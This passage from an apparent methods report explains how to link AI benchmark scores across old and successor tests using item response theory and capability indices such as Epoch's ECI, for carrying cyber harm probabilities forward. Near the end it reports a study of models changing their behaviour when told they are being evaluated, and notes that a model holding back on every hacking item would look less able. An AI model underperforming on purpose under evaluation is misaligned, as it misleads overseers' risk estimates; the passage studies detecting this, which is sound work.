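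One convention for the zero and unit is enough only if shared models connect all the benchmarks, directly or through other benchmarks. If half the benchmarks share no models with the other half, each half needs its own zero and unit, and nothing in the scores relates the two scales. The fitting procedure will still produce a difficulty for every benchmark, because the penalty on large values selects one of the many solutions the data allow. An evaluator should therefore check which models connect the old benchmark to its successor before using the result.

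Data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of its index show what such a check can find. The data include scores on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). Like the index, the counts below treat one model at two reasoning settings as two entries.

| Pair of benchmarks | Entries with both scores | Both scores between 10% and 90% |
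|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and FrontierMath | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME | 5 | 0 |
| OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath | about 40 | 8 |

GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, which shows that the second is much harder but not how much harder. GSM8K has to be linked to OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath through other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, which need not be about mathematics. The link between OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath is better, but six of its eight useful entries are OpenAI models, and two of those six are GPT-5 mini at different settings. Even an index with well over a hundred models can depend on a few related ones to link a new benchmark to the rest.

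The quality of the scores varies too. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and took the other scores from developers and public leaderboards, where the tools and prompts often differ between models. When a model had several scores under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which tends to raise the scores of models that people have tested more often.

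### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this framework, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it now calculates from 41 benchmarks. The ECI uses the same curve, but Epoch AI fits it with Bayesian statistics, generating thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the scores instead of looking for the single best set. A model's ECI is its average ability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

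The new version also has a more realistic description of noise. It treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1:

score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), where k = (1 − 4s²) / (4s²)

Here μ is the score that the curve predicts and s is the benchmark's own noise level. The standard deviation of the score is 2s × √(μ(1 − μ)), which equals s when the predicted score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at 50% and 4.4 points at 95%. Luck would produce the same spread on a test of 25 equally hard questions. A noisy benchmark gets a larger s, so its scores have less influence on the result.

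A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 0.001 and 0.999. This keeps a perfect score from implying infinite ability, but the finite value is partly an artefact of the replacement. On the old benchmark in the running example, 99.9% converts to an ability of 4.6, whether the model is just good enough to get everything right or far better. To limit this problem, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after adjustment for each benchmark's scale. The model's extreme scores are still used, but at least four more informative scores help to estimate its ability.

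Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by fixing two models instead of one benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150. These scores show no uncertainty, although Epoch AI's estimates of the two models' abilities are uncertain, as they are for other models. If one plausible set of values gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a raw ability of 1, GPT-5 a raw ability of 3 and a new model a raw ability of 4, the new model's ECI is 130 + 20 × (4 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 160. If another plausible set gives 1.2, 2.8 and 4, the same calculation gives 165. Uncertainty about the distance between the two reference models becomes uncertainty about the new model's ECI, and it grows with the new model's distance from them. The rows of a harm table would be uncertain in the same way once placed on the index. An evaluator should therefore compare a model with a row within each plausible set of values, instead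 of comparing two published averages.

Slopes matter as much as difficulties. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
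| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally hard by the index's definition, but a score of 80% corresponds to an ECI of about 163 on WeirdML and 152 on ARC-AGI. A harm table based on ARC-AGI scores would have rows much closer together in ECI than one based on WeirdML scores.

WeirdML, which has the shallower slope, is better for linking because its expected score stays between 10% and 90% from an ECI of about 118 to 173, while ARC-AGI covers only 135 to 156. ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes it better at separating similar models. Near the middle, a lucky gain of five percentage points raises the estimated ability by about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and by only one on ARC-AGI. A wide spread of task difficulty, and so a shallow slope, has clear advantages for a successor that has to overlap with a saturated benchmark and still leave room for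 later models.

### What an index score means in practice

An ECI of 155 has no meaning on its own, so Ho and colleagues compared their abilities with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, while METR's original estimates were 5.4 and 138. Individual benchmarks usually gave a worse fit. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

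This is good evidence that the index tracks something beyond the benchmarks in it, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish between two models released in the same month. The models span several years in which almost every measure of AI rose, and any two rising measures will correlate strongly over such a period. Using a harm table usually means deciding whether a new model falls above or below a given row, which requires the finer distinction.

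The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also tried to give the scale meaning by adding people to it. The lab took published human scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group of people as if it were a model. The groups scored as follows on the scale of Ho and colleagues.

| Group | Estimated ability | When the best AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
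| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not by the time of the analysis |
| Top performer | 4.53 | not by the time of the analysis |

GPT-5 has an ability of 2.81 in this version. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers' place is based on two scores of 90%, one from a leading player of a game about recognising places and the other from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. If the figures were reliable, they would be attractive for harm tables, because a panel can imagine "as good as a domain expert" more easily than a percentage on a list of puzzles.

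The order of the groups also depends on leaving out eight of the 38 benchmarks, most of which test common sense. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. The index measures difficulty by how AI models do, and most of the average human's scores came from tasks that people find easy but AI models have found hard. The link between benchmarks therefore changes with the kind of test-taker, which is a failure of population invariance. An index fitted to AI models can rank those models, but it isn't a sound basis for telling a panel that a model has reached the level of a human expert.

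### Weaknesses at the hard end

A successor benchmark's place on the index is uncertain because the benchmark is both new and hard. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

The running example shows how noise there can push the difficulty estimate upwards. The successor has difficulty 2 and slope 1, so models of ability 0 and 0.5 should score 11.9% and 18.2%. Suppose they are the only models tested, and that their abilities are known from the old benchmark. If they score 12.6% and 17.3%, the curve through those points has a slope of 0.74 and a difficulty of 2.60. If the errors are reversed and they score 11.2% and 19.1%, the estimated difficulty is 1.65. Errors of the same size can therefore raise the estimate by 0.60 or lower it by only 0.35, so on average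 the benchmark looks harder than it is.

With the difficulty at 2.60, a model that scores 25% on the successor gets an ability of 1.12 instead of 0.90, which moves it from just inside the harm table to just beyond the top row. A model that scores 50% gets 2.60 instead of 2. These estimates overstate the danger until stronger models take the benchmark and their scores reveal the rest of the curve.

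The original fitting method made matters worse because it gave a gap between 1% and 3% no more weight than a gap between 50% and 52%, though the first is about 14 times as large in logits. The beta distribution assumes less noise at low scores, so small differences there count for more, but the high scores are still missing. It is also unclear from the scores which curve is right at the extremes, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted just as well as the S-shaped curve when Ho and colleagues tried it. The two shapes agree in the middle but differ near the ceiling and the floor, where the scores linking an old benchmark to its successor usually lie.

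Using one score per benchmark creates another weakness. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the index counts it twice, even though the split adds no new answers. For example, Epoch AI's index of cyber skills treats each of the four levels of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges as a separate benchmark. Epoch AI also considered entering the 41 tasks of ExploitBench separately, but averaged them instead. Either choice is defensible, but separate entries would have given ExploitBench many times the influence. Item-level data would avoid the problem, but developers often publish only totals.

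Epoch AI warns that a model's index value may also shift when new results arrive, even if the model's own scores stay the same, because the index is a joint calibration. Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random 100 times. The estimated yearly progress of the best models had a median of 0.54 and stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials, so the broad trend depends little on that choice. The position of a new benchmark with few scores will be less stable. Anyone who attaches harm probabilities to an index should therefore record which version they used.

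Developers could distort an index by training for popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks whose results leading developers publish and once from benchmarks whose results they don't. The first estimates were 0.12 higher on average, or two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. The test used only 19 benchmarks and averaged over models, so it can't rule out that a particular developer has trained for a particular benchmark.

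### How governments and developers use such indices

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids several of these problems by running the tests itself. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and compared it with other models on a scale built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It used answers to individual tasks, not totals, and gave every task the same slope, as in the Rasch model. CAISI kept the software tools and computing budgets comparable across models. It weighted five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally, so dividing a cyber benchmark in two would change its weight relative to other cyber benchmarks but would not give cybersecurity more weight overall.

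On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 12 times DeepSeek's. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had appeared about as capable as models released two months earlier. The difference shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter.

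In the same evaluation, CAISI also used IRT to estimate a dangerous-skill score. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in its CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark and estimated the full score, 32%, from the difficulty of those tasks. The same technique could estimate a model's score on an expensive successor benchmark at a fraction of the cost, if the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks is already known from other models' results.

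Anthropic has used its own version of the ECI in decisions about risk since April 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results with Epoch AI's public ones, so Anthropic says the index's values are not comparable with the public ECI. Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's position uncertain.

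Anthropic uses the index to see whether AI is speeding up AI research, not to estimate the probability of misuse. It fits one straight line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, and compares their slopes. With Mythos Preview included, progress appeared to have accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Such tests produce many false positives. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated data without acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the change to human research.

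For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported an index value of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. It calculated the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic used the value to support its judgement that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but gave more weight to staff's experience of working with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also has a section on the index.

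### A general index or a cyber index

Cybench is one of the 38 benchmarks in the framework of Ho and colleagues, so its curve could convert each Cybench score in a harm table into a value on the framework's general capability index. A new model's value on that index could then show where the model falls among the table's rows, without anyone running a cyber test. The general index draws on far more data than any index of cyber skills, and harder benchmarks keep extending it as old ones saturate.

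The shortcut works only if hacking skill rises in step with general ability. Opus 5 offers some support for this, because Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill there to general improvement. Opus 5 is also a good test of the shortcut, because its general capability value is nearly the same as that of Claude Mythos 5.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
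|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index | 162.1 | 161.3 | not compared here |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 99 | 132 | 2 |
| Complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz | 4 | 13 | 0 |

OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software without guidance. On both tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 well ahead of Opus 4.8 but behind Mythos 5. The general index is approximately right but misses an important difference, since a model that builds three times as many complete exploits from scratch could be much more useful to an attacker.

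The error could be larger for a specialised model. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. If a developer trained a small model mainly for hacking, its poor results in science and mathematics would lower its general value. In the running example, the model that scores 25% on the successor has a hacking ability of 0.90. If its other results put its general ability at 0, the general index would place it at the 20% row instead of just below the 35% row. If they put its general ability at 2, the index would place it more than a full row beyond the table.

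An index built from cyber benchmarks reduces this risk. *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch AI builds such indices. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark curves from the general index fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks in that field alone. The general index has almost no cyber benchmarks, so for the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first adds 34 of them and refits everything together, then fixes the curves and re-estimates ability in the same way. A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 does as well on cyber benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

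The first version of the index, from June 2026, used about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI placed the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, so mixing scores from the two Mythos versions would have obscured the difference.

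An index built from more relevant benchmarks has fewer and less precise scores to work with. Epoch AI read some of the scores off published charts. It also had to set a maximum score for ExploitGym, because not every vulnerability in the benchmark can be fully exploited. It chose 65%, after the benchmark's developers estimated that 60–70% can be, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. The number of attempts also varies, from one on most benchmarks to sixteen on OpenAI's simulated networks. This matters little if every model on a benchmark gets the same number, because extra attempts then only make the benchmark easier, but it would distort the link if some models got one attempt and others sixteen.

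A cyber index is still broader than most steps in a harm table. The benchmarks in the June version mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws it has been told about, and one tests defence. No unsaturated benchmark in that version isolates the skill of finding flaws in source code. A panel that gave probabilities for writing malware was considering yet another skill.

Epoch AI also scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can't be used to tell whether hacking skill is growing faster than general ability. A harm table still works if its rows and the new model are on the same version of the scale, because only their relative positions matter. But the yearly rise of the Cyber ECI doesn't measure how fast models are approaching a dangerous row.

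For a harm table based on Cybench, the cyber index is therefore the better choice whenever a new model has informative scores on several cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI requires only two scores between 5% and 95% to calculate a value for a field, which is a weak requirement for a safety decision. The evaluator can use the general index as a check. If a model's general and cyber values correspond to very different rows of the table, the evaluator should look for a reason, such as specialised training or a faulty test, before using either.

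## Checking that both benchmarks measure the same ability

Anchor items, shared models and capability indices all assume that one number, ability, accounts for a model's results on both benchmarks. If those results also depend on something else, the link still converts every new score into an ability on the old scale, but evaluators may read the wrong row of the harm table. They can look for warning signs by checking whether one ability predicts the scores well enough, whether different groups of models give the same link, whether some items favour one group, and whether items depend on one another among models of equal ability.

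### Is one ability enough?

Suppose the old benchmark tests only hacking, while the successor also requires models to navigate a large codebase. A developer that trains a model to handle large codebases will raise its successor score, and evaluators will mistake the gain for better hacking. The harm probability they carry over will then be too high, and it will be too low for a model that is an expert at hacking but navigates large codebases poorly.

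A simple test is to compare each model's actual scores with the scores predicted from a single number for its ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model and chose it for simplicity. Their predictions were still good, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. But the errors differed by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Random errors would not divide by developer like this, so this is weak evidence that companies train for different skills.

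Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across many benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to computer-use tests, such as OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may have affected so small a component.

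Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. Either one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, or the tasks need separate abilities and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. But if the abilities are separate, a developer can improve a model's hacking alone, and a link based on models that improved at everything together would give inaccurate harm probabilities for that model.

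An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index that uses four abilities instead of one predicts left-out scores much better. The four cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests, and none is specific to hacking. But only 6% of the extension's table of scores is filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the analysts added assumptions, for example that new releases in a model family tend to improve. The extension is therefore better evidence that one ability is too few than that these four are the right ones.

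### What the study of 56 benchmarks found

Benchmark names are a poor guide to whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 tested safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept their developers said they measured, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models more alike than benchmarks in different groups. They left out four benchmarks on which models' scores hardly differed and four with answer-format problems.

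They also used IRT to compare benchmarks in pairs, a test that evaluators could apply to an old benchmark and its successor:

1. Take the same number of items from each benchmark, pool the models' answers, and hide 20% of them.
2. Fit the Rasch model to the remaining answers, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark.
3. Predict the hidden answers from each fit and compare the AUC, which is the chance that a fit gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

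If separate abilities predict the hidden answers no better than one shared ability, there is no sign that the two benchmarks should be on separate scales. The average improvements in AUC from using separate abilities were as follows.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Two with the same capability concept | 0.012 |
| One of reasoning, one of knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two with the same safety concept | 0.032 |
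| One of refusing harmful requests, one of not refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

The capability results are encouraging for linking, because even a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark fit one scale about as well as two benchmarks for the same concept. But many pairs of safety benchmarks for the same concept had rank correlations near or below zero.

How a benchmark is marked also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues predicted how well two benchmarks agreed from both whether they tested the same concept and whether they used the same marking method. Sharing a marking method had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). An old benchmark and its successor may therefore agree partly because both use a language model as the judge. Evaluators can test for this by adding a third benchmark that measures the same skill but is marked differently.

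A benchmark may also correlate more strongly with tests of a different ability than with tests of the ability it is meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes ambiguous situations and asks questions whose correct answer is often that nobody can tell. A model may get these wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Evaluators could compare a harder hacking benchmark's average correlation with other hacking benchmarks to its average correlation with ordinary programming benchmarks. If the programming correlation is higher, the harder benchmark may mainly measure programming.

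The study covered only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, so it did not include benchmarks like Cybench, where models work through many steps. Its methods also work only when scores vary between models. On a saturated benchmark, most of the remaining differences between models are due to chance, so its scores correlate weakly with those on any other benchmark. A low correlation near the ceiling therefore isn't evidence that the successor measures something else. Evaluators should run these tests on models from the overlap window.

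### Why a good average fit can mislead

Defenders of a single scale can reply that it predicts most scores well. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 of the benchmarks considered. Four of these benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long practical tasks. When Zhu held out each of the four in turn, a plain average of the other 11 explained 77% of the variation in its scores. Using three factors instead raised this only to 81%, and with some prediction methods the average did better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten common benchmarks. However, it interpreted this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which test the same thing.

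Some of this agreement comes from scores rising together over time, as with the match between the index and METR's time horizons. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the held-out scores. Removing the part of each score that release date predicts lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

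Errors at the top of the ranking matter most for a harm table, and a good overall fit can hide them. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, separating general ability from benchmark-specific skills and from differences between the people and groups who submitted the models. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

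A good average fit can also hide a general index's errors on specialised models. Suppose an index covers 20 benchmarks, including the successor from the running example. A new model has a general ability of 0.90, so the index predicts a score of 25% on the successor. But the developer has trained the model heavily on hacking, and it scores 60%. On the other 19 benchmarks, each prediction is off by 3 percentage points. The average error is only 4.6 points, which looks like a good fit. Yet a score of 60% on the successor corresponds to an ability of 2.41, more than one and a half rows above the index's estimate.

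Zhu recommends two tests of whether a new benchmark measures something that existing ones don't. The first removes the effect of release date and checks whether the benchmark forms a factor of its own. The second checks whether several factors predict its scores better than one average does. An evaluator who wants to link the benchmark to an old one hopes it will fail both tests. However, a benchmark can also fail because the sample has too few models to show a second ability.

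### Do different groups of models give the same link?

Population invariance requires the link to be the same regardless of which group of models is used to estimate it. This can fail even when a single ability predicts scores well within each group. For example, reasoning models may gain more from their extra thinking on the successor's long tasks than on the old benchmark's short puzzles. The successor would then be easier for them, relative to the old benchmark, than for other models.

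To check whether both benchmarks measure the same ability, evaluators estimate the link separately for each group of models, such as reasoning models and others, and compare the results near the scores listed in the harm table. In an invented example, three reasoning models and three other models have the same scores on the old benchmark but different scores on the successor.

| Old score | Ability on the old scale | New score, reasoning models | New score, other models |
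|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| 67.9% | 0.5 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 81.8% | 1 | 37.8% | 18.2% |

The successor has a slope of 1 in both groups, but its difficulty is 1.5 for reasoning models and 2.5 for the others. A new model that scores 25% has an ability of 0.40 if we use the link for reasoning models and 1.40 if we use the link for the others. An ability of 0.40 is less than halfway from the 20% row to the 35% row, and 1.40 is well beyond the table's range. A link halfway between the two gives the earlier value of 0.90, which is 0.50 too high for reasoning models and 0.50 too low for the others.

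The error is largest when evaluators build the link with one group of models and use it for another. If they built it using only older models without reasoning, they would overestimate a new reasoning model's ability by one unit, and the harm probability would be too high. If reasoning instead helped more on the old puzzles, the probability would be too low. The transcript judges underestimated the first reasoning models, which shows that a method tested on one kind of model can fail badly on the next.

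Evaluators also need to know how large a gap between the two groups chance could produce. They can estimate this by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the gap each time. With three models in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even the largest possible gap, counted in either direction, will occur in at least 10% of them. With four in each group, that minimum falls to about 3%. Variants of one base model are not independent evidence, so evaluators should give them all the same label in each shuffle.

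Comparisons by developer or between open and closed models work the same way, provided the test conditions match. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from that of its supporting software. Among the 35 runs with enough overlap to separate the two, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. The pairing usually has little effect, but it can matter a lot for individual models. With one company's scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o solved 26%, compared with 38–39% in two other scaffolds. An evaluator who compared developers using only that scaffold could wrongly conclude that the link between the benchmarks differs by developer.

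Two groups of models can differ in average score without a failure of invariance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, found that closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average and open models 50.7%. The closed models may have more of the ability being measured, so the audit compares models of equal ability.

If the gap is real, evaluators should use the link for the new model's own group. If that group has too few models for a reliable link, they should report results from both links and treat the higher ability estimate as possible.

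### Items that favour some models

A single item can also favour one group, so that test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of solving it. This is called differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose that, among models of ability 1, those from one developer solve an item 70% of the time and those from another solve it 40%. If the item's slope is 1.5, its difficulty is 0.84 higher for the second developer's models.

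Leaked anchors are one cause. Another is that one developer may train its models more on a particular programming language. Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous skills, because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it, however skilled the model is. The experts behind the first harm table assumed that attackers could use the model's full abilities. If evaluators count refusals as failures, they will underestimate both the model's ability and the probability of harm.

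The effect on the link depends on whether the shifts in item difficulty cancel. If some items are harder for a group of models and others are easier by the same amount, the group's overall score hardly changes. But if a fifth of the successor's items are one unit easier for one developer's models, the benchmark's difficulty for those models falls by roughly 0.2. A score of 25% from one of them then indicates an ability of about 0.70, but the standard link gives 0.90.

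*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, November 2026) shows how common such shifts can be even when an item's content is supposed to stay the same. The researchers tested about 100 language models on translations of two benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics problems, in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (general knowledge, in seven). They compared versions of an item rather than groups of models, but the calculation was similar. For each language, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors and aligned the scale with English. They then measured how far the difficulty of every other item had moved.

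| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with a significant shift | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift, in logits | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Because the most stable items served as anchors, the shares would be lower for the benchmarks as a whole. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle translation better. Even so, the study suggests that old tasks updated for new software may not keep the same difficulty. Their slopes may not carry over either, since item slopes were even less stable across languages than difficulties.

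DIF tests need enough models in each group. The audit of refusals could compare only OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11, because no other named developer had enough. When evaluators find an item with DIF, they can repair it, drop it, or give it a separate difficulty for each group.

These group comparisons don't show whether a link suits a particular new model. Person-fit statistics help by measuring how unusual a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is for its estimated ability. A model that solves the hardest items but fails the easiest ones has a poor fit. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested one such statistic on models they had told to be extremely cautious because they were being evaluated. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour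 on only one category of items, but 35% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on every item.

A model that behaves differently on every item can look like an ordinary model with a different ability. On a hacking test, a model that held back on every item would seem less able than it is, and its estimated harm probability would be too low. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the runs with a change on every item, but a newly released model may have no earlier results.

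### Items that depend on one another

IRT also assumes local independence, which means that among models of equal ability, success on one item gives no information about success on another. If a model has a 50% chance on each of two items, it should solve both 25% of the time. Two hacking tasks in the same simulated network can violate this assumption, because a model that cannot get a tool to run there will fail both. Chained subtasks violate it more directly, because a model that fails to gain access to a server will also fail to steal files from it.

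Dependent items provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Cybench's guided mode has 171 subtasks from 40 tasks, or about 4.3 per task. If results within a task had a correlation of 0.5 among models of equal ability, the 171 subtasks would provide about as much information as 65 independent items, by the survey formula used earlier for related models. An analyst who ignored this would be too confident about a model's place in the harm table, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

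Dependence can also bias the ability estimate. When items succeed and fail together, IRT software tends to overestimate their slopes, because the extra agreement looks like a strong relationship with ability. Suppose an analyst estimates the successor's slope as 1.5 when it is really 1, but estimates its difficulty correctly. A score of 25% then gives an ability of 1.27 instead of 0.90, so the harm probability is too high. A score of 75% gives 2.73 instead of 3.10, so the probability is too low.

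The usual test of local independence is Yen's Q3. For each model and item, the analyst subtracts the predicted chance of success from the actual result, 1 or 0, and then calculates the correlation of these differences between every pair of items. If the items are locally independent, the correlations should be close to zero. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that about 1% of item pairs in HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, and 0.2% of pairs in GSM8K exceeded the usual threshold of 0.20. Local independence is therefore a reasonable approximation for some benchmarks made of separate questions. But Hardy and colleagues, with their much larger sample of models, found dependence between items under all six statistical structures they tried.

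A fixed threshold doesn't work well with few models, because correlations of 0.2 often arise by chance when there are only 20. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a better method. It simulates data in which the items are independent, analyses them in the same way as the real data, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the simulated pairs exceed it. A benchmark with 40 items has 780 pairs, so about 39 would exceed the threshold even without dependence. Evaluators should look for many more than that, or for a cluster of pairs from the same environment.

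The simplest remedy is to treat each environment or chain as one item with several possible scores, such as the number of steps completed. A testlet model instead adds a shared effect for each group of related items, so that the dependence doesn't distort the ability estimate. *Spatial Dependencies in Item Response Theory* (2025) notes that testlet models require the analyst to define the groups in advance. This is easy for hacking tasks when the benchmark's files show which tasks share an environment.

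### When one label covers several abilities

Benchmarks that share the label "safety" can measure different abilities. In a study published in August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then used the 134 models with complete data to look for abilities that the benchmarks shared. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

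Five of the eight benchmarks carry the label "harm refusal", but they don't all belong to the same factor.

| Benchmark | Factor | How answers are marked |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal strictness | Language model as judge |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal strictness | Specially trained language model |
| AHB | Refusal strictness | Language model as judge |
| Do-Not-Answer | Truthfulness | Automatic classifier |
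| AdvBench | Contextual harm | Search for set phrases |

The contextual-harm factor contains only one other benchmark, which is also the only other one marked by searching for set phrases. The factor may therefore partly reflect the marking method, which would fit the results of the 56-benchmark study. The number of factors is also uncertain. When the researchers fitted a model with several abilities directly to the individual items, the results clearly ruled out a single ability, but two abilities scored better than three on one criterion.

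Suppose experts had estimated the chance that a chatbot helps a would-be attacker at each HarmBench score, and evaluators later replaced HarmBench with Do-Not-Answer because both have the same label. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness is 0.01, so a model's result on the new benchmark would give little information about which of the experts' estimates applies to it. The carried probabilities would be too high for some models and too low for others, and evaluators could not tell which.

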